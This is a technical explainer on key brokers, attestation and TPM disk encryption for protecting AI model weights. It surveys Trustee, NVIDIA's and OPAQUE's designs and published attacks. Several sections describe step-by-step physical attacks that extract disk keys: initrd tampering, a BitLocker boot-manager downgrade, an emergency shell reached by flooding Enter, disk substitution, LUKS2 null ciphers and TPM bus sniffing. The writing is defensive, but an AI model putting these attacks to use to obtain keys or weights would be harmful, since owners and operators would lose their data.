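The Confidential Containers project, which runs ordinary container workloads inside confidential VMs, maintains a set of services called Trustee for checking this evidence. Confidential Containers' *Attestation with Trustee* divides the work among three of them:

- The Key Broker Service receives requests from VMs and releases secrets, which Trustee calls resources.
- The Attestation Service checks that the evidence carries valid signatures and compares the measurements with reference values.
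- The Reference Value Provider Service stores those values.

Inside the VM, a program called the Attestation Agent collects the evidence. In the exchange shown in Ortiz's 2024 slides, the VM requests a nonce, then sends its evidence with a temporary public key. The Attestation Service endorses that key in a signed token, which also contains its findings. The VM presents the token when it requests a secret, and the Key Broker Service returns the secret encrypted. Someone who copies the token cannot decrypt the secret without the temporary private key.

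Red Hat's *Introducing Confidential Containers Trustee* compares two general ways to arrange such checks. In the passport model, a machine sends its evidence to a verifier and then presents the results to the services that need them. In the background-check model, the machine sends its evidence to the service it is requesting something from, and that service forwards the evidence to the verifier. In both models the broker relies on the verifier's results, so an intruder who controls the Attestation Service can obtain keys without compromising the broker.

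For a machine with a GPU, the agent collects the GPU's evidence first and puts a hash of it into the evidence that the processor signs:

```
CPU evidence = Sign_CPU( measurements || H(n, T, H(GPU evidence)) )
```

The formula is simplified, but it shows that the host can't swap in a report from a different GPU on the way to the broker, because the inner hash would no longer match.

#### Two policies and a weak default

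Trustee's attestation policy determines whether a machine is in a good state and gives each device a status such as "affirming", "warning" or "contraindicated". A separate resource policy determines which secrets a machine with that status may have. Because the policies are separate, an administrator can update the reference values without changing the rules about secrets when a vendor releases new firmware.

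The default resource policy, much weaker than the rest of the design, allows every request unless the evidence comes from Trustee's own test program. According to the documentation, this proves only that the request came from a genuine confidential environment, whatever software was running there. An outsider who could reach the broker might therefore rent a confidential VM from a cloud provider, run their own program in it and collect the keys.

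This is easy to miss in testing. NVIDIA's *Attestation*, a guide to setting up a local Trustee, has the reader send a request from an ordinary computer and treats the refusal as success. The refusal shows that the services are running, and NVIDIA says the set-up is for evaluation only. But the default policy that refuses this request would still grant one from the rented VM.

The documentation suggests a stricter rule, which requires this condition:

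```
input["submods"]["cpu0"]["ear.status"] == "affirming"
```

As written, it checks only the processor. Trustee reports each device separately, so an owner who wants the key's release to depend on an approved GPU has to add a condition for the GPU.

### NVIDIA's reference architecture

NVIDIA's 2026 reference architecture uses Trustee to run licensed models on a customer's hardware. According to NVIDIA's *Attestation and Key-Release Flow*, the model provider builds and signs the VM's system image, encrypts the model files and writes the key-release policy. The operator of the customer's cluster configures the hardware and starts the VM from that image. The VM then sends evidence about its processor, GPU and software, all tied to a fresh nonce.

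The verifier rejects unexpected firmware or software, disabled security features, an unapproved GPU state, and evidence that relies on revoked certificates. The broker confirms the VM's identity and the result of this check, then sends the model key into the VM over a secure channel. The workload decrypts the model files only after it receives the key, and does so in protected memory. The service then begins to accept requests. The encrypted files can stay on the customer's ordinary storage throughout.

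NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* states that the cluster's operator runs the machines but should never see the weights, the keys or the VM's memory. The operator can still delete the workload or cut off its network, and the architecture does not protect against either. The threat model also excludes physical attacks, side channels (leaks through timing, power use and similar effects), vulnerable software inside the VM and a compromised administrator of the key-release service.

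The last exclusion is important because, in NVIDIA's flow, the model provider uploads the keys to an on-premises key-management system. If the customer's own staff administer that system, they can get the weights by changing the policy, despite the encrypted memory and attested GPU. NVIDIA assigns key release to a separate authority, which by default doesn't administer the cluster. The model provider should check that the actual deployment maintains this separation.

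Other companies now sell similar arrangements. Corvex (2026) claims in a press release that its product never lets the private key for the handoff leave the GPU's protected memory or unencrypted weights enter the computer's main memory. If so, there would be less to protect than in NVIDIA's flow, where the workload reads the files inside the VM. CoreWeave, a cloud provider, announced in October 2026 that customers' key-management systems can require attestation from its infrastructure before releasing a secret.

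### OPAQUE's Weight Custody Manifest

Each of these products states its release conditions differently. OPAQUE, a company that runs AI workloads in confidential environments, has proposed a common format called the Weight Custody Manifest. According to Help Net Security's *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (2026), a model builder uses it to sign the conditions under which someone else's infrastructure may decrypt the weights. OPAQUE's chief platform officer, Imran Siddique, said its purpose is to protect the model from the customer.

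The exchange works like Trustee's. The workload gets a single-use challenge from a broker. The processor then produces evidence that covers the challenge, a measurement of the workload and a transport key, and the GPU does the same if the builder requires it. The relay between servers A and B would therefore fail here too. The broker checks certificates, signatures, revocation status and freshness before it encrypts the decryption key for that workload.

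OPAQUE has published a developer preview. All 91 of its public tests use artificial evidence and skip the cryptographic check of the GPU, so passing them shows only that the reference code follows its own rules. The public demonstration runs the broker and the workload in a single ordinary Python process with a placeholder key.

OPAQUE says it also ran the exchange on an NVIDIA H100 GPU and on separate AMD and Intel confidential servers in two public clouds. That is better evidence, but it comes from the company itself, and it is unclear from the description whether a single run verified a processor and a GPU together. OPAQUE also reports that two independent builds of its software produced the same output across 5,948 files. This helps others check that the program matches the published code, but it doesn't test the protocol.

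The manifest also can't make the hardware trustworthy. A broker can't distinguish a signature made inside a genuine chip from one made with a key an attacker has extracted. OPAQUE cites published research on such attacks but doesn't claim to solve them.

### A key for each checkpoint

Model weights usually live on shared storage that many servers read, so there is no single TPM to which an owner could seal them. The usual answer is to encrypt each checkpoint with its own random data key and then encrypt, or wrap, that data key with a second key that only the broker can use:

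```
stored file    = Encrypt(data key 17, checkpoint 17)
wrapped key 17 = Wrap(wrapping key, data key 17)
```

The encrypted checkpoint and its wrapped key can be kept together on the shared storage. A server that needs checkpoint 17 sends the wrapped key to the broker and attests. If the policy allows it, the broker unwraps the data key and returns it encrypted for that server's temporary key. The server reads the terabytes of checkpoint data directly from storage, so the broker only has to handle the 32-byte key.

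By default, Trustee stores each secret as uploaded, without wrapping it, under a three-part path, so an owner could upload the data key for checkpoint 17 as a separate resource. Its connection to hardware security modules (HSMs) also stores the secrets themselves. An owner who wants wrapped keys can connect an external key-management system through a plugin.

#### One hundred servers and forty checkpoints

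Suppose 100 identical GPU servers share 40 checkpoints of 1 TB each. Without a broker, the more sensible design seals only the wrapping key, once in each server, so that any server can unwrap any data key by itself. Comparing a broker with this design is fairer than comparing it with sealing every data key to every TPM, which would take 4,000 sealed copies, plus another 100 for each new checkpoint.

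| Event | The broker keeps the wrapping key | Each TPM seals the wrapping key |
|---|---|---|
| Enrol 100 servers | 100 identity records and one set of reference values | 100 sealed copies |
| Approve a new boot image | Add its reference values | Sign the image, if the seal uses a signed policy |
| Replace a mainboard | Replace one identity record | Make one new sealed copy |
| Revoke one server | Remove one identity record | Create a new wrapping key, seal it 99 times and rewrap 40 data keys |

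**Enrolling.** The administrator records the EK of each server's TPM and takes reference values from a server he trusts. In Keylime, he registers each server with `keylime_tenant --command add` and supplies a file with the expected boot state, as Red Hat's *Configuring Keylime for measured boot attestation* shows. Servers with the same hardware, firmware and software can normally share that file. He then lists which checkpoints each server may open. Letting every server open all 40 gives up much of the benefit if someone breaks into one server.

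If the mainboard of server 37 fails and its TPM is lost with it, an administrator using a key broker removes the old EK and registers the new one. The storage and the other 99 servers need no changes. Replacement is almost as easy with sealed keys, as long as someone has a copy of the wrapping key or a server that can still unseal it has the new chip's public sealing details. In both designs, the administrator has to get the new EK from a trusted source, because an intruder could try to register his own machine as the replacement.

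**Revoking.** If server 61 is stolen while switched off, an administrator using a broker can remove its record so that it can't obtain any more keys. Keys it held only in memory are normally lost when the power goes off. With sealed keys, the thief can boot the server, and its TPM will unseal the wrapping key. If he also has the wrapped data keys, which take up only a few kilobytes, he can read any of the 40 checkpoints he obtains before the owner re-encrypts them under new data keys.

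An intruder who breaks into server 61 while it is running is a harder case, because he can copy any keys the server has already received, and removing the server's record doesn't take them back. Keylime's `delete` command stops Keylime from monitoring a server but doesn't erase anything from it.

The broker's log lets the owner re-encrypt only the checkpoints whose keys were exposed. If it shows that server 61 received the keys for checkpoints 7 and 12, the owner encrypts those two again under new data keys. At 2 GB a second, their combined 2 TB takes about 17 minutes, compared with more than five and a half hours for all 40 checkpoints. Rewrapping the old data keys would take only a moment but wouldn't help, because the intruder already has the unwrapped keys. Re-encryption also can't protect any decrypted weights the intruder has already copied.

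Revocation by record requires an identity that the machine's operator can't choose, such as a TPM's EK. Trustee lets an owner label each VM through "init-data", a field that becomes part of the signed evidence, and its documentation suggests putting unique identifiers there. But the host fills in that field when it starts the VM, so the operator of a revoked host could start a VM with another VM's label. To exclude a physical machine, the policy should rely on an identifier that comes from the processor.

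The owner would also like to know when an approved machine should no longer have its key. Keylime's repeated quotes partly meet this need for physical servers. For confidential VMs, MITRE's *Framework for Continuous Remote Attestation* (version 0.9.6, a draft for public review) describes attestation at launch as well established and continuous attestation as largely undefined. For now, a confidential VM that attested correctly in January may still be using the same key in June without anyone having checked it again.

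### The broker as a target

Tang's designers refused to store disk keys because a service that holds all of them is worth attacking, and a key broker is such a service. An intruder who fully controls the broker can read the keys or change the policy without forging any evidence.

In Trustee, the second may be easier. Whoever has the administrator's private key can set the resource policy to `--allow-all` with one command, or add the hash of his own software to the reference values. Installing Trustee with Docker Compose, a common tool for running groups of containers, generates this key and leaves it in a file in the Trustee directory. The owner should move the key to another machine before he uploads anything valuable.

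An HSM behind the broker protects secrets from someone who steals the broker's disk, but an intruder inside the running broker can request them just as the broker does. The Key Broker Service works with unencrypted secrets, so Trustee fetches each one from the HSM in readable form. An external key-management system that limits and logs each unwrapping would at least slow the intruder and leave a record outside the intruder's control.

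Keylime's split key is stronger because the verifier never has enough of the key to decrypt the payload. It is less convenient, since the administrator's tool has to deliver the other share. If the server keeps that share on its own disk so it can restart unattended, a thief who copies the disk needs only the verifier's share.

Whether this is worse than Tang depends on the attacker. Someone who steals Tang's private key still needs the disk headers, but someone who breaks into the broker may find keys that are usable as they are. The broker protects much better against someone who puts a copied drive in a laptop on the office network, because the laptop can't produce the server's quote.

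### When the broker is down

If the broker fails, servers that already have their keys keep working. A server that restarts or needs a checkpoint it hasn't opened before has to wait for the broker to recover.

A training run saves checkpoints at intervals, and each one needs a new data key that must be wrapped. If only the broker can wrap keys, an outage also stops the run from saving encrypted checkpoints. Public-key wrapping avoids this by letting each server create a data key and encrypt it with a public wrapping key. The broker is then needed only to open the checkpoint later.

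An owner can run several brokers, but each one needs access to the wrapping key and is another place from which it can leak. Extra brokers also don't protect against mistakes in the policy. If all 100 servers install new firmware overnight and nobody has added its reference values, they will all fail attestation at the next restart. The owner can fix this by adding the values in one place, which is quicker than repairing 100 separate seals. Updating one server first and checking that it gets its key is safer.

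Confidential VMs also need up-to-date certificates and revocation lists from the processor and GPU manufacturers. A site that wants to restart without an internet connection has to keep local copies and refresh them, because an outdated list may omit hardware the manufacturer has since revoked.

It also makes sense not to make every disk depend on the broker. If the server's TPM unlocks a root disk that contains nothing secret, the server can still start, accept an administrator's login and report why attestation failed, while the model files stay encrypted.

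### Starting the broker itself

A key broker must load its own keys when it restarts. If they are on an encrypted disk, something other than that broker must unlock the disk.

Confidential Containers requires Trustee to run in a trusted environment and suggests a local server, a trusted third party or another confidential environment. The project's documentation described official support for running Trustee inside Confidential Containers as still in development. NVFlare's *HashiCorp Vault and Trustee KBS Joint Deployment Guide* pairs Trustee with Vault, a widely used program for storing secrets. It keeps both in a secure data-centre environment, even in production, but requires the clients to run on confidential hardware.

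A cloud customer may not want to trust the provider's data centre, since attestation was meant to avoid that. The cloud provider kvant raises this problem in *Who verifies the verifier?* (2026) and wants to reduce trust to parts that someone can measure, namely the hardware, the evidence, the reference values and the policies. The broker can attest too, but then another verifier has to check its evidence, and that verifier also has to start somehow. The chain has to end with something the customer controls directly, such as a small machine in the customer's office or a person who enters a passphrase.

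The broker's software needs the same care as the software it checks. In its guide, NVIDIA tells readers to install version 0.21.0 of Trustee but warns that this version's installation file downloads whichever program images are currently labeled "latest". NVIDIA lists exact hashes to use instead. An owner who doesn't use them can't be sure which verifier he is running.

For a single site, a passphrase is probably the best choice if someone can get there within an hour or two, because a broker rarely restarts and a person can inspect the machine before typing the passphrase. If nobody can get there in time, two brokers at different sites can unlock each other's disks, as two Tang servers can, except that each broker first checks the other's boot state. The owner still needs a recovery key in case both brokers lose power at once, and it shouldn't be stored on a disk that the brokers unlock.

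## Does an expected boot state prove that the right system is asking?

A PCR shows only what some program measured into it. If an attacker changes something that nobody measured, or that the policy ignores, the PCRs still match and the TPM releases the key. Ubuntu's developers say that a TPM unlocks a disk only if the hardware and early boot software are still the ones the owner trusted, but that claim is disputed.

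An expected boot state does not prove that the right system is requesting the key. Researchers have demonstrated attacks that exploit this on Ubuntu, Fedora, NixOS, IncusOS, Windows and several systems for confidential VMs. The attacker needs physical access or control of the storage, but does not have to break the TPM. Sealing the key to more registers stops some of these attacks, but others work even when every register holds the right value.

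### An initrd that the policy leaves out

Security Innovation, a security-testing company, demonstrated the simplest case on a computer running Ubuntu 22.04. Clevis had bound the disk to PCRs 0, 2, 4, 7 and 8, a selection similar to those in several online guides.

The company's engineer, Max Arnold, connected the drive to a second computer. He couldn't read the encrypted partition there, but the boot partition was unencrypted because the initrd has to run before anything can decrypt the disk. He added four lines to the initrd script that gets the passphrase from the TPM. After he put the drive back, the computer booted as usual and printed the passphrase on its screen. He writes that the attack takes minutes with a little preparation.

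GRUB had measured the altered initrd into PCR 9, which the policy didn't include. Arnold describes PCR 8 as covering the kernel, but TianoCore's walkthrough of GRUB puts the kernel command line there and the kernel file in PCR 9. If TianoCore is right, the policy probably relied on Secure Boot to protect the kernel.

An attacker may not need to remove the drive. The forum thread *Security 'Oversight' Lets Attackers With Physical Access, Access Some Encrypted Linux Systems* summarises a report by the security company ERNW. On Ubuntu, someone who enters the wrong passphrase several times can reach a debug shell and alter the initrd with tools from a USB stick. Fedora's debug shell lacks the USB modules for this, but its rescue initrd has them.

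Arnold proposes binding the disk to PCR 9 as well. BSides Las Vegas' *PCR 9* (2024), the abstract of his conference talk on the attack, also suggests putting the initrd into a signed kernel image.

To add PCR 9 to an existing set-up, Security Innovation says to run the Clevis binding command again with the longer list of registers. That command creates a new keyslot but leaves the old one in place with its weaker policy, so an altered initrd can still use the old keyslot until the administrator removes it. The administrator must also renew a policy on PCR 9 after each kernel update. Arnold warns that the remedy may not work with boot loaders other than GRUB.

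### An old boot program with a valid signature

Measuring a program doesn't help if the policy accepts every version of it. Neodyme's *Windows BitLocker* shows this for BitLocker, Windows' built-in disk encryption, which seals its key to PCRs 7 and 11 by default. As on Linux, PCR 7 is the same for every version of the boot manager (the Windows boot loader) signed under one certificate. Windows also uses PCR 11 differently from systemd. As Pulse Security's *Mashing Enter to bypass full disk encryption with TPM* (2023) explains, Windows extends it immediately after unlocking the disk, so that later programs can't request the key again.

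From 2005 to 2022, the Windows boot manager left the disk's key in memory if it failed to start Windows and loaded a recovery system over the network instead. A researcher known as Rairii found the flaw in August 2022, and Microsoft fixed it that year, but the old boot manager's signature is still valid.

Neodyme's researcher connected a laptop to his own computer with a network cable and had it load the old version. The TPM released the key, Windows failed to start, as he had arranged, and the laptop then loaded Linux, which he used to search the memory for the key. He didn't have to open the case. PCR 11 didn't prevent the attack, because he didn't need the TPM a second time.

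When Secure Boot is on, distributions' signed kernels block direct access to memory, so the researcher downgraded Linux too, by starting an old Debian kernel and exploiting a known vulnerability in it. That kernel also had a valid signature. A Linux server that seals its key to PCR 7 alone is open to the same kind of attack.

Neodyme gives two remedies that work without a PIN:

- Binding BitLocker to PCRs 0, 2, 4 and 11. PCR 4 records the hash of the boot manager, so an old version no longer passes. Firmware and boot manager updates then lead to recovery prompts more often, and the policy can't stop an attack on an undiscovered flaw in the current version.
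- Applying Microsoft's update KB5025885, which installs a boot manager signed under a certificate from 2023. The old boot manager can still start, but it produces a different value in PCR 7, so the TPM refuses. In 2025 Neodyme called the process fairly involved and not yet fully rolled out.

Microsoft had also tried an automatic fix for a similar flaw, but withdrew the update within a month because of compatibility problems. On Linux, pcrlock gives the first kind of protection.

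### A shell inside an approved boot

Even a policy that covers the exact firmware, kernel and initrd can fail, because approved software can do something its owner didn't expect. Pulse Security found an example in 2023 while testing a client's appliance, which had to restart unattended in a potentially hostile place. The machine ran Ubuntu 20.04, and its initrd, built with dracut, used Clevis to unlock the disk.

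While Clevis waits for the TPM, the screen shows a passphrase prompt so that a technician can type one if automatic unlocking fails. systemd sends a single request for the passphrase and accepts an answer from either Clevis or the keyboard. The tester plugged in a small circuit board that imitated a keyboard and pressed Enter continuously, and Linux registered about 70 presses a second. The empty answers used up the permitted attempts, and systemd's rate limit on guesses kept Clevis from unlocking the disk in the meantime.

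After a minute or two, systemd gave up and opened an emergency shell with full privileges inside the initrd. There, the tester ran the Clevis tools by hand, and the TPM released the key, sometimes after a few tries. He occasionally got the same result by pressing Enter rapidly himself.

No PCR had changed, because no new program had started. Boot-phase words don't help either, since the shell opens before systemd extends PCR 11 with "leave-initrd".

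Pulse Security recommends two kernel options, `rd.shell=0` and `rd.emergency=reboot`, which make the computer restart instead of opening a shell. The options protect the disk only if an attacker can't remove them, so the policy has to cover the kernel command line. On a GRUB server, PCR 7 alone doesn't cover it.

They also don't affect a shell that opens before the kernel starts. Red Hat's *CVE-2025-4382* describes machines on which GRUB unlocks the disk with the TPM. If an attacker damages the file system's main record, GRUB finds nothing to start and enters rescue mode with the disk already unlocked and the key in memory. Red Hat rates the flaw moderate because the attacker needs physical access and the ability to edit that record.

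### A substituted disk

The initrd can also run correctly and still start the wrong system. inks' *Bypassing disk encryption on systems with automatic TPM2 unlock* (2025) summarises a January 2025 blog post by the researcher oddlama, who attacked two real systems this way, one using Fedora with Clevis and the other NixOS with systemd-cryptenroll. A prepared attacker needed about ten minutes with the machine.

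The cause is that the initrd finds the root disk by an identifier anyone can read and copy. Planas (2025), in *Protecting against rogue devices in openSUSE with Full Disk Encryption*, explains what follows:

1. The intruder gives an encrypted disk of his own the same identifier and installs it in place of the original.
2. The server starts its genuine firmware, boot loader, kernel and initrd, so every PCR has the expected value.
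3. The TPM releases the secret, but it doesn't open any keyslot on the intruder's disk. systemd therefore asks for a passphrase.
4. The intruder enters the passphrase that he chose for his disk. The disk opens, and the initrd starts the system on it.
5. That system sends the TPM the sealed blob from the original disk. The PCRs still match, so the TPM releases the secret again, and this time the intruder receives it.

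The chain of measurements stopped one stage too early. Planas, who works at SUSE, says the company had described the attack internally months before oddlama's post.

#### IncusOS

IncusOS, an operating system for servers that run containers and virtual machines, used Secure Boot, a unified kernel image, PCR 7 and a signed policy for PCR 11, which gave its developers reason to think it was safe. When a user asked about oddlama's attack in the forum thread *Potential LUKS encryption bypass through filesystem confusion*, a developer replied that the "leave-initrd" measurement would probably stop it. He also thought the attack would not matter anyway, because IncusOS runs its programs only from a read-only partition that the kernel checks against a hash in the signed image.

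Both arguments were wrong. According to OSV's *CVE-2026-32606* (2026), the default PCR 11 policy let the TPM release the key to the fully booted system as well as to the initrd. The root disk also held configuration, so an intruder could put a systemd unit (an instruction to start something at boot) on his substitute disk and use it to request the key.

The entry rates the flaw's severity as high, at 7.6 out of 10. The intruder can read or alter the real disk and then put everything back without leaving a trace. IncusOS fixed the flaw in March 2026 with an update that binds existing disks to a new policy. The update doesn't change the volume key, so OSV advises owners to wipe and reinstall a server if they suspect someone had physical access to it while it was shut down. IncusOS considers owners safe if they can confirm that all downtime was scheduled. This test is useful for servers with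 good monitoring because the attack requires a restart.

#### Extending PCR 15 when the disk opens

The IncusOS fix uses PCR 15. The TPM releases the secret only while this register still holds its starting value of zero, and systemd extends it as soon as an encrypted disk opens:

```
before the disk opens   P15 = 00...00
after the disk opens    P15 = H(00...00 || m)
```

Here m is the value that systemd derives from the disk's volume key.

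At a normal restart, PCR 15 is zero, so the TPM releases the secret and the root disk opens. Opening the disk changes PCR 15, and no program can unseal the secret again until the machine resets. If the intruder's disk opens first, that also changes PCR 15, so his system can't unseal the secret.

The defence doesn't stop Pulse Security's attack, because no disk has opened when the emergency shell appears. It also depends on the measurement reaching the TPM. In *Is tpm2-measure-pcr really an additional security?* (Diorcet, 2025), an engineer securing an industrial computer points out that systemd reports an error if it fails to extend PCR 15 but continues the boot. Someone who can block messages to the TPM could therefore keep PCR 15 at zero. Asked whether encryption prevents this, Poettering replied that systemd doesn't encrypt its PCR measurements.

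#### Why openSUSE chose a different check

openSUSE rejected this policy because of its updates. With pcrlock, the same policy protects the disk key and the PIN for updating the policy. If it required PCR 15 to be zero, the TPM would refuse the PIN as soon as the root disk opened. Somebody would have to enter it by hand at every update, which defeats the purpose on an unattended server.

openSUSE therefore leaves the policy usable and checks the disk before starting the system on it. At the end of the initrd, a service called measure-pcr-validator compares PCR 15 with a value that the server predicted earlier, and it stops the boot if they differ. An intruder who doesn't know the genuine volume key can't produce the expected value with his own disk. A missing measurement also fails the check, because the register is then still zero.

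openSUSE's boot tool, sdbootutil, makes the prediction. It needs a password to read the volume key, so it makes a new one only when something relevant changes, such as the number of encrypted disks. It signs the prediction with a private key on the server and copies the prediction, the signature and the public key to the unencrypted boot partition.

Planas admits that the signature adds little, because an intruder can reach the public key too. This may be a serious weakness. An intruder knows his own disk's volume key, so he could calculate the matching PCR 15 value, sign it with his own key and replace all three files. The check would then accept his disk unless something else authenticates the public key, such as a measurement that the pcrlock policy covers. Planas doesn't describe such a measurement, so an owner who relies on this service should find out whether his version makes one.

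In *DOSing the TPM to leak the rootfs encryption key*, Borzenkov (2025) objects for a different reason. He wants a default that prevents automatic decryption but still lets an ordinary user into the machine to repair it. He doesn't care whether an attacker can start a fake system, as long as that system can't get the key. Planas (username aplanas) answers in the same thread that the user can add a kernel command-line option that skips the check. This changes the PCRs, so the TPM does not release the key and the user has to enter a passphrase.

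#### Several encrypted disks

With more than one encrypted disk, PCR 15 depends on the order in which they open. Suppose the initrd opens a root disk and a swap disk:

```
root first   P15 = H( H(00...00 || m_root) || m_swap )
swap first   P15 = H( H(00...00 || m_swap) || m_root )
```

systemd opens disks in parallel, so either order can occur. Three disks have six possible orders, and four have 24. The order also matters under the policy that requires a zero, since whichever disk opens first changes the register and the TPM then refuses to release the other secrets.

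openSUSE uses a second service, measure-pcr-generator, to open the disks in a fixed order. Planas calls it ugly. He suggests that systemd could instead check the log of measurements against a signed quote and look for each disk's digest there, whatever the order. On many servers, it is simpler to let the TPM unlock only the root disk and keep the keys for the other disks in files on it. This doesn't work for a disk that the initrd itself needs.

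Diorcet also points out that an intruder could install his own root disk and present the genuine one as the disk for /var, the directory for data that changes. If the measurement of his disk fails, the PCRs still hold the expected values, and the initrd unlocks the genuine disk for him.

Poettering (2025), in *Is tpm2-measure-pcr really an additional security?*, replies that the design assumes one encrypted file system and offers no protection against using a disk in the wrong role. He also says that PCR 15 was meant to identify the installation after the disk is unlocked, so that other secrets can depend on it, and not to control the unlocking.

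He nevertheless prepared a change to systemd meant to stop partitions from being used in the wrong place. A few months later, Planas said that a new component, systemd-validatefs, did something similar to openSUSE's check at the file-system level. Such a check can keep the genuine root disk from being used as /var. But if it relies only on information inside the file system, it can't recognise an intruder's disk, because the intruder can copy that information.

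systemd 260 added a more direct option. According to systemd's *crypttab*, the manual page for the file that lists encrypted disks, `fixate-volume-key=` specifies the expected hash of a disk's volume key, and systemd refuses to attach a disk whose key has a different hash. It checks each disk separately, so the order doesn't matter, and the refusal comes before any program on the disk can run.

The TPM policy or a signature must cover the part of the initrd that holds the expected hash, because otherwise an intruder could change the hash. The hash also differs between servers, which makes this option awkward for a vendor who builds one signed image for thousands of machines. The option seems better than either use of PCR 15 for an owner who builds an image for each server, or whose policy covers a locally built initrd.

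### An altered LUKS2 header

All these checks identify a disk by its volume key. The LUKS2 header also specifies what the computer does with that key, and an attacker can edit the header.

Trail of Bits' *Vulnerabilities in LUKS2 disk encryption for confidential VMs* (October 2025) reports flaws of this kind in eight confidential computing systems. In these systems, the host is a potential attacker that supplies the disk and can change its contents.

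LUKS2 lets the header name the cipher, and one permitted choice was `cipher_null-ecb`, which returns the data unchanged. The researchers found two ways to use it:

- The host sets the null cipher for a keyslot as well as for the data. That keyslot then opens with any passphrase, so the host can make up a disk without knowing any of the VM's secrets.
- The host takes a genuine header and changes only the cipher for the data. The VM's own passphrase opens the untouched keyslot and yields the genuine volume key, but the VM then stores its data without encryption.

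Either way, the VM treats the disk as secure, so it writes secrets where the host can read them and accepts configuration that the host has written. The company had no indication that anyone had used the flaws in a real attack.

The maintainers of cryptsetup, the program that opens LUKS2 disks, said the format was never intended to protect against tampering in this setting, and that they keep null ciphers for compatibility with older disks. Version 2.8.1 refuses a null cipher for a keyslot if the passphrase isn't empty. This stops the made-up disk but not the edited header, because the version still permits a null cipher for the data.

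The edited header matters for ordinary servers too. The disk still yields the genuine volume key, so a check of PCR 15 or of the volume key's hash should pass. Trail of Bits studied confidential VMs and didn't test this, but it follows from what those checks measure. A server that relies on either check to detect substituted disks should also check the disk's header.

#### Authenticating the header

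Trail of Bits gives three ways to do this. In each, the computer first copies the header into protected memory, then opens the disk with that copy. If it checked the header on the disk and then read it again, an attacker could replace the header between the two reads.

| Method | What it detects | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Authentication code over the whole header | Any change | The machine needs a secret key before the disk opens; an older genuine header and its code still match |
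| Check of the listed settings | Weak ciphers, extra keyslots, unexpected options | The program has to check every setting that matters |
| Measuring the header into the TPM or the attestation evidence | A change to any measured setting | A legitimate change also alters the measurement |

Trail of Bits prefers the authentication code, and Flashbots and Fortanix used it in their fixes. Five other projects chose to check the settings, which is easier to add for existing disks.

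The company's sample program for that check accepts only one keyslot, requires a standard AES cipher for both the keyslot and the data, and allows no tokens. An owner can't use it unchanged on most of these servers, because systemd-cryptenroll and Clevis store their information in tokens and a recovery key needs a second keyslot. He would have to list the exact tokens and keyslots he expects.

None of the three methods protects the data itself from tampering. LUKS2 normally encrypts data without authenticating it, so someone who controls the disk can still damage the data or restore an old copy even if the header is intact.

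### Which of these flaws affect a key broker

A key broker moves the decision to another machine, but it still decides on the basis of measurements.

| Flaw | Does it affect a broker? | What the operator can require |
|---|---|---|
| Altered initrd | Only if the policy ignores the initrd's measurement | The approved initrd's digest in PCR 9 or 11 |
| Old signed boot program | Only if any valid signature is enough | Digests of current versions only |
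| Shell in the initrd | Yes | An image that restarts after a failure |
| Substituted disk | Yes, unless the evidence identifies the disk | The right value in PCR 15 |
| Altered LUKS2 header | Yes | A patched image that checks the header |

The first two rows favour the broker, because the operator can withdraw an old version from every server by deleting its reference values in one place.

This approach does not stop someone who reaches the emergency shell on a server that gets its disk key from a broker. He can have the TPM sign a fresh quote with the expected values. The quote is genuine and covers a temporary key that he controls, so the broker sends him the disk key. A log of the release may help the owner notice this afterwards, particularly if no restart was due.

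To detect a substituted disk, the verifier should check PCR 15 against a value that depends on which key the server requests. The key for the root disk should require a value of zero, because no disk should be open yet. A key for model files, requested later, should require the value recorded for that server's own root disk. The broker's operator can store this value with the server's identity, and the verifier can use the event log to allow for measurements made in different orders. Since version 259, systemd can also measure which keyslot opened a disk and whether the secret came from the TPM or another method. A verifier could use that record to detect that somebody had typed a passphrase.

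Successful attestation didn't prevent the header flaws in confidential VMs. Trail of Bits advises anyone who relies on attestation to reject evidence from versions that predate the fixes.

Tang doesn't check the boot state at all, so none of these attacks makes its decision any worse.

### Current defaults

Administrators have to set up most of this protection themselves. By default, systemd binds new disks to no PCRs and measures neither the volume key nor the keyslot. The crypttab option `tpm2-measure-pcr=` turns on measurement of the volume key into PCR 15. systemd can check the volume key's hash only if the administrator supplies the expected hash.

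Users can easily bind a disk to PCR 15 and forget to turn on the measurement. The register is then still zero when the intruder's disk opens, so the binding doesn't stop him. In *Full disk encryption bypass on systems using TPM*, errorteapot (2026) complained to Fedora in May that systemd-cryptenroll doesn't warn about this, and asked whether Fedora could turn on the measurement by default.

The reply favoured leaving the change to systemd's developers, because changing PCR 15 in Fedora alone might break existing set-ups. The ticket stayed open. The reply also said that Fedora's default use cases shouldn't be vulnerable in practice, given what the attack requires. This is plausible for a standard installation, since Fedora's installer doesn't set up TPM unlocking. But that reasoning doesn't cover anyone who has added automatic unlocking with Clevis, the set-up that oddlama attacked.

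openSUSE does the most of the four by default. In addition to pcrlock, it has a tool that predicts the PCR 15 value and checks that the measurement is enabled for the encrypted disks.

On Ubuntu, the answer depends on how the owner set up encryption. Clevis, the usual choice for a root disk on an ordinary installation, lets the owner choose which TPM registers to seal the key to. According to an old bug report, *Cryptsetup-initramfs cant deal with tpm2-device option*, systemd's TPM option worked on Ubuntu only for disks other than the root disk. The published attacks on Ubuntu by Pulse Security and Security Innovation both targeted systems using Clevis, so they don't establish whether Ubuntu's built-in TPM encryption would release its key to a substituted disk.

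## Can someone who holds the hardware get the key out?

The attacks in the previous section misled the software around the TPM. A thief who has taken the server, or a technician left alone with it for an hour, can instead attack the chip, its wires or the memory. Sealing relies on the TPM to withhold the key until the right boot, and a key broker relies on a TPM or a processor to sign accurate evidence. Tang needs no trusted chip in the client, but the volume key still ends up in the client's memory.

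Researchers have extracted secrets at each of these points, sometimes with equipment that costs less than $200. Much depends on whether the TPM is discrete or firmware. A discrete TPM is a separate chip, soldered to the mainboard or mounted on a small plug-in module. A firmware TPM is a program that runs in a protected part of the main processor, such as AMD's Secure Processor or Intel's Management Engine.

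### Listening to a discrete TPM

When a discrete TPM unseals a secret, it sends the secret to the processor over a few slow data lines. In *Evil Maids Hate This Trick*, a thesis on physical attacks against unattended computers, Mohamad traces the problem to 2005, when Kursawe and colleagues recorded the traffic on those lines and found the secrets in plain text. Their TPM was in a socket, which made the lines easy to reach. Andzakovic later soldered wires to the tiny pins of the TPM in a Microsoft Surface 3 and did the same with a cheap programmable circuit board. Pucher and Grebeniuk used small clips instead of solder and completed the attack during a 30-minute talk.

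PCRs offer no protection here because the attacker leaves the boot files unchanged. The server boots normally, and the TPM releases the secret as it should.

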